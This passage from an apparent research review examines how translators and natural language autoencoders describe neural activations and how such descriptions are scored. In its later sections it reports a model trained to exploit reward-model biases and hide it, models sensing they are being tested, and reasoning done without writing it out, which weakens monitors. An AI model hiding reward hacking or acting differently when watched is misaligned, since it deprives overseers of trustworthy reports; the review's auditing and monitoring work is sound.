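| picks out the same objects in the original world | 43.24 | 70.81 |
| covers all the targets, perhaps with extra objects | 51.44 | 84.23 |

The first measure is harsher than it looks because many rules share a target set. Five objects allow only 31 non-empty target sets, while in an average world about 57 of the 72 rules pick out at least one object. If UniReps drew its examples evenly from all these combinations of world and rule, no translator could name the exact rule more than about 55 per cent of the time.

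The second measure accepts any rule that gives the right targets, so it has no such ceiling. It adds only 5 percentage points, which means that equivalent wordings explain few of the failures. Only 61 per cent of the outputs were well-formed rules, and the malformed ones account for most of the failures.

UniReps attributes the errors to the translator choosing each token separately. Suppose the translator has three candidate descriptions for a vector: "red or circle" with a probability of 0.4, "not blue" with 0.3 and "not green" with 0.3. The most likely first token is "not", the most likely second is "or", and the most likely third is the blank. The translator then writes "not or", which is none of the candidates and could not result from a search through the 72 rules.

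The 70.81 per cent figure applies only to the well-formed outputs. It is useful to someone who discards the malformed ones, but they get no description for 39 per cent of the vectors.

### What the check leaves out

A well-formed output that passes the check has passed only in the world that produced the vector. A denotation table is a much stricter test because it compares the description and the vector in other worlds. For example, "red" and "red or circle" differ only on circles that are not red. About a quarter of the 80,730 worlds contain no such circle, and in those worlds the check would accept either rule in place of the other.

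The check also compares the output with the original targets rather than with the listener's decisions. If the listener treats the vector as "red or circle" and the translator writes "red", the output counts as correct even though it misdescribes what the vector does.

A complete test would have needed only 27 runs of the listener, one for each kind of object, to show everything that a vector picks out. One could then compare the result with the translator's rule or with all 72 rules. Comparing it with all 72 would make the translator unnecessary in this small game. A trained translator is useful when there are too many possible descriptions to list.

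### Translating without pairs

UniReps could train on pairs of vectors and rules because it had generated the rules. Levy and colleagues had no such pairs when they translated agents' messages about photographs into English. The photographs came from MSCOCO, a collection of about 117,000 images with five English captions each. Each message consisted of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to use it to find the target among ten pictures.

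To build the translation system, the researchers took a language model trained on English and adapted it to the agents' messages. In the last stage they used back-translation, in which the system translates a sentence into the other language and learns to recover the original from the translation. They also trained it to repair damaged sentences.

| Distractors in the game | Game accuracy (%) | BLEU | CLIP score |
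|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 80.2 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Pictures from other categories | 78.4 | **9.21** | **0.191** |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Same category, such as giraffes | 70.5 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| *Untrained agents* | *13.6* | *0.07* | *0.151* |

BLEU measures the overlap with the closest of the five captions. The CLIP score is a separate network's rating of how well a text fits a picture. Human-written captions scored 0.29, so the best translations closed a little under 30 per cent of the gap between the untrained agents' score and the human score.

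The BLEU scores are low partly because the method is difficult. When Levy and colleagues used it to translate Chinese captions into English, it scored only 5.65, although they had far fewer Chinese captions than messages. But the untrained agents are a weak baseline, because a system that learned nothing from their messages may have failed to write normal captions at all. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would be more informative, because it would show how much of the overlap is stock wording.

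Neither score compares the translation with the message. One translation ended with "and a mouse" although there was no mouse in the picture, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the usual length of the captions the system was trained on. An error is harder to notice when the caption is true of the picture but doesn't match the message. This could happen if a message conveyed only the camera angle and the translator produced "a giraffe in a field".

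Levy and colleagues leave a better check to future work. It would translate the message into English and back, then use the agents' own receiver, which the current test leaves out, to assess how much of the original was preserved.

### Descriptions with known answers

Researchers now train similar translators for the activations of language models. This is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of an activation in advance.

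LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, avoids this problem by trying to put a known property into a model's activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the researchers give the model a "control prompt" designed to do this, and another language model writes a question and an answer about the property. They then train a describer to produce the answer from the activations and the question.

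In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user asks the model for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The describer is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the expected answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this approach by training the describers on a wider range of tasks and testing them on tasks very unlike the training tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard recipe as a combination of the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after an activation.

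For both methods, a description is correct if it matches something the researchers already know. This makes scoring easy but limits training to properties that somebody can plant or look up. The question can also affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names.

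The oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the input text from the activation, which often contains enough information to do this, and then answering from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound. If the text is "my daughter starts school tomorrow" and the oracle reports that the user is a parent, the model may have represented the user as a parent, or the oracle may have recovered the sentence and inferred this from it.

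*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) deliberately separates these two steps. One network reconstructs the input text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers from the reconstructed text alone. This stops a leading question from affecting what the first network reads out of the activation. But the first network's output is then explicitly a reconstruction of the input, and any further inference comes from the second model.

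### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which needs no known answers. Its verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and its reconstructor turns the description back into a vector R(*z*). Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states the standard for a good description: "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction."

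The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − R(*z*)‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and *h̄* is the mean activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean. Both networks start as copies of the model under study and first learn from Claude's summaries of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

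Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this standard tests the wrong thing. An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can identify it too.

The argument has the same form as the earlier one about multiplying every message by an invertible matrix. Let π be any reversible change of wording, such as exchanging "dog" and "bread" everywhere. Make the verbalizer write π(*z*) instead of *z*, and make the reconstructor undo the exchange before it does anything else:

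R′(π(*z*)) = R(π⁻¹(π(*z*))) = R(*z*)

A text about dogs now gets a description about bread, but every activation gets the same reconstruction as before, so the reconstruction score is the same as for the true version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the objective does not require the description to be readable or to be connected in meaning to the activation. They rely on the initial summaries, and on a penalty for departing from their style, to keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

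### An autoencoder that starts from falsehoods

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much depends on those summaries. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries. For the other, they asked Claude to make every statement false. They then had Claude judge how many of the autoencoders' claims fitted the text:

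| Initial summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before (%) | Plausible claims after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The autoencoder that began with false summaries eventually reconstructed almost as well as the normal autoencoder, but it still wrote almost nothing plausible. Training also made the normal autoencoder's descriptions less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

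The false summaries were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached 0.67, so the correct last word may account for most of the summaries' score. The experiment therefore shows that a description can score well even if most of its claims are false, but not that a description with no true content would score as well.

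In a milder test, the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Training removed it in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to identify any of them. The same training pressure does not remove false claims that vary with the text, because those can help identify the activation.

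Larger models do better. According to the same source, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder described texts read by Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of its claims about general themes were plausible, as were 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoders for Qwen, whose claims were much less often plausible.

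Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. This does not indicate that the claims are true, because paraphrasing and translation preserve false claims as well as true ones.

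Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalize false ones directly. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout a longer run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

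### The activation, the input or the describer

Even a true description of an activation may add nothing to what anyone could learn by reading the input. The title of *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises this question. Privileged information is whatever the activation reveals beyond the input and the describer's general knowledge.

Many tests cannot answer this question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored their autoencoders on five tasks with known answers, but they note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. They use the tasks only to compare autoencoders with each other.

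Bazzani and Mossing designed a better test. They chose three facts about a text that might help a model predict the next word but that the model would rarely state: the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it the text in one condition and only descriptions of four to eight activations from that text in the other. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

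This is good evidence that the descriptions draw on something the model encodes but cannot readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so at least some of the facts can be inferred from it. The describer's extra training might have made it better than plain Qwen at drawing such inferences. One could test this by giving another copy of Qwen similar training in describing *texts* and seeing whether its descriptions help as much.

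The describer's knowledge is a more serious problem when the test model has had special training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with an autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without searching the training data, and some descriptions named the Oxford study.

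But the researchers built the autoencoder from the same specially trained model, so the describer had also been trained on text about the study. They acknowledge this and interpret the result as drawing out information stored in the model. That is useful for an audit, but it doesn't show that the particular activation contained the name.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to separating the two. They applied autoencoders built for the original models to fine-tuned versions, including some trained to keep a secret word. When they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the autoencoder describe the difference, they recovered the word for most of those models. The autoencoder would not have learned the word from the original model, so the word must come from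 the difference between the activations.

Another control changes only the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores a fixed list of phrases against an activation, much as Andreas and colleagues scored each phrase in an inventory by the beliefs it gives a listener. It then swaps in another activation and checks whether the ranking changes. A describer that relies on the phrases alone fails this test, but one that merely rebuilds the input would pass.

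### Descriptions that predict behaviour

The remaining standard is whether a description correctly predicts what the model will do, or would do if something changed. This standard is the closest to the one in the reference game, where a description has to predict which objects the decoder accepts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a prediction about a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and descriptions of its activation at the end of that line pointed to "rabbit". The researchers edited a description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ = R(*z*′) − R(*z*), to the original activation:

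*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the edit produced the intended rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

This result counts against the worry about exchanged words, because if the reconstructor decoded "mouse" as something else, the edit would not make the model write about mice. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because adding a "mouse" direction could have the same effect on an activation that never contained "rabbit". Replacing the activation completely with R(*z*′) is a stricter test. In that test, the rhyme did not change in Opus 4.6, but it changed consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

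In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, often before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers confirmed this lead when they found faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

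Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They detected this suspicion at a rate above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Steering the model towards or away from the suspicion moved the rate in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

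Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that encodes only how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way. As with "the lemon" and "the yellow sphere", two descriptions fit the same cases, so cases that fit only one of them are informative. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. In these two, the descriptions seem to reflect evaluation as a *topic*, with no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

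Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a judge could tell from the description alone if a mark on a wrong option had influenced a model's answer. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but more training and improved versions of the autoencoder did not raise them further.

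They also report a discouraging result from Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Lindsey (2026) concludes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer problems.

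### What would replace the decoder and the worlds

Suppose somebody wanted a denotation table for an activation. The part of the language model after the layer that contains the activation would take the place of the decoder. Other prompts would take the place of the sampled worlds. The researcher would insert the same activation *h* at a chosen position in each prompt *c* and record M(*c*, *h*), the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word:

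rep(*h*) = (M(*c*₁, *h*), M(*c*₂, *h*), …, M(*c*ₙ, *h*))

This half of the comparison is possible, but it has two complications that the reference game does not. One is that, as in any patching experiment, information also travels through paths that bypass the inserted activation. Bazzani and Mossing found, for example, that an autoencoder trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed six secret words more reliably when they gave it activations from earlier layers. A table for one activation therefore covers only part of the information the model uses.

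There are also too many prompts to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, whereas *Neural Babel* has 27 kinds of object. Any sample leaves out nearly all of the possible prompts, and which ones to include is a matter of judgment.

The other half, rep(*e*), is the greater obstacle. Anyone can evaluate the formula "green and not triangle" on any object, but "the model takes the user to be Russian" does not imply a definite probability for each next word in a soup recipe or a chemistry question. Without a rule that turns the description into predictions, there is no exact table to compare with rep(*h*).

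The predictions have to come from a person or a separate language model that relies only on the ordinary meaning of the words. Inserting the reconstructor's output R(*e*) into the same prompts and comparing the results is not enough, because an autoencoder that exchanged "dog" and "bread" in its descriptions would pass that test perfectly.

An approximate table could use simple questions instead of probabilities, such as whether the model answers in Russian. The reader would predict the answer for each prompt twice, once with the description and once without it, before the researcher inserts the activation and records what happens. The gain in accuracy with the description would measure what it adds to the reader's own knowledge. A third set of predictions, made with a description of a different activation, would show whether the gain depends on having the right description.
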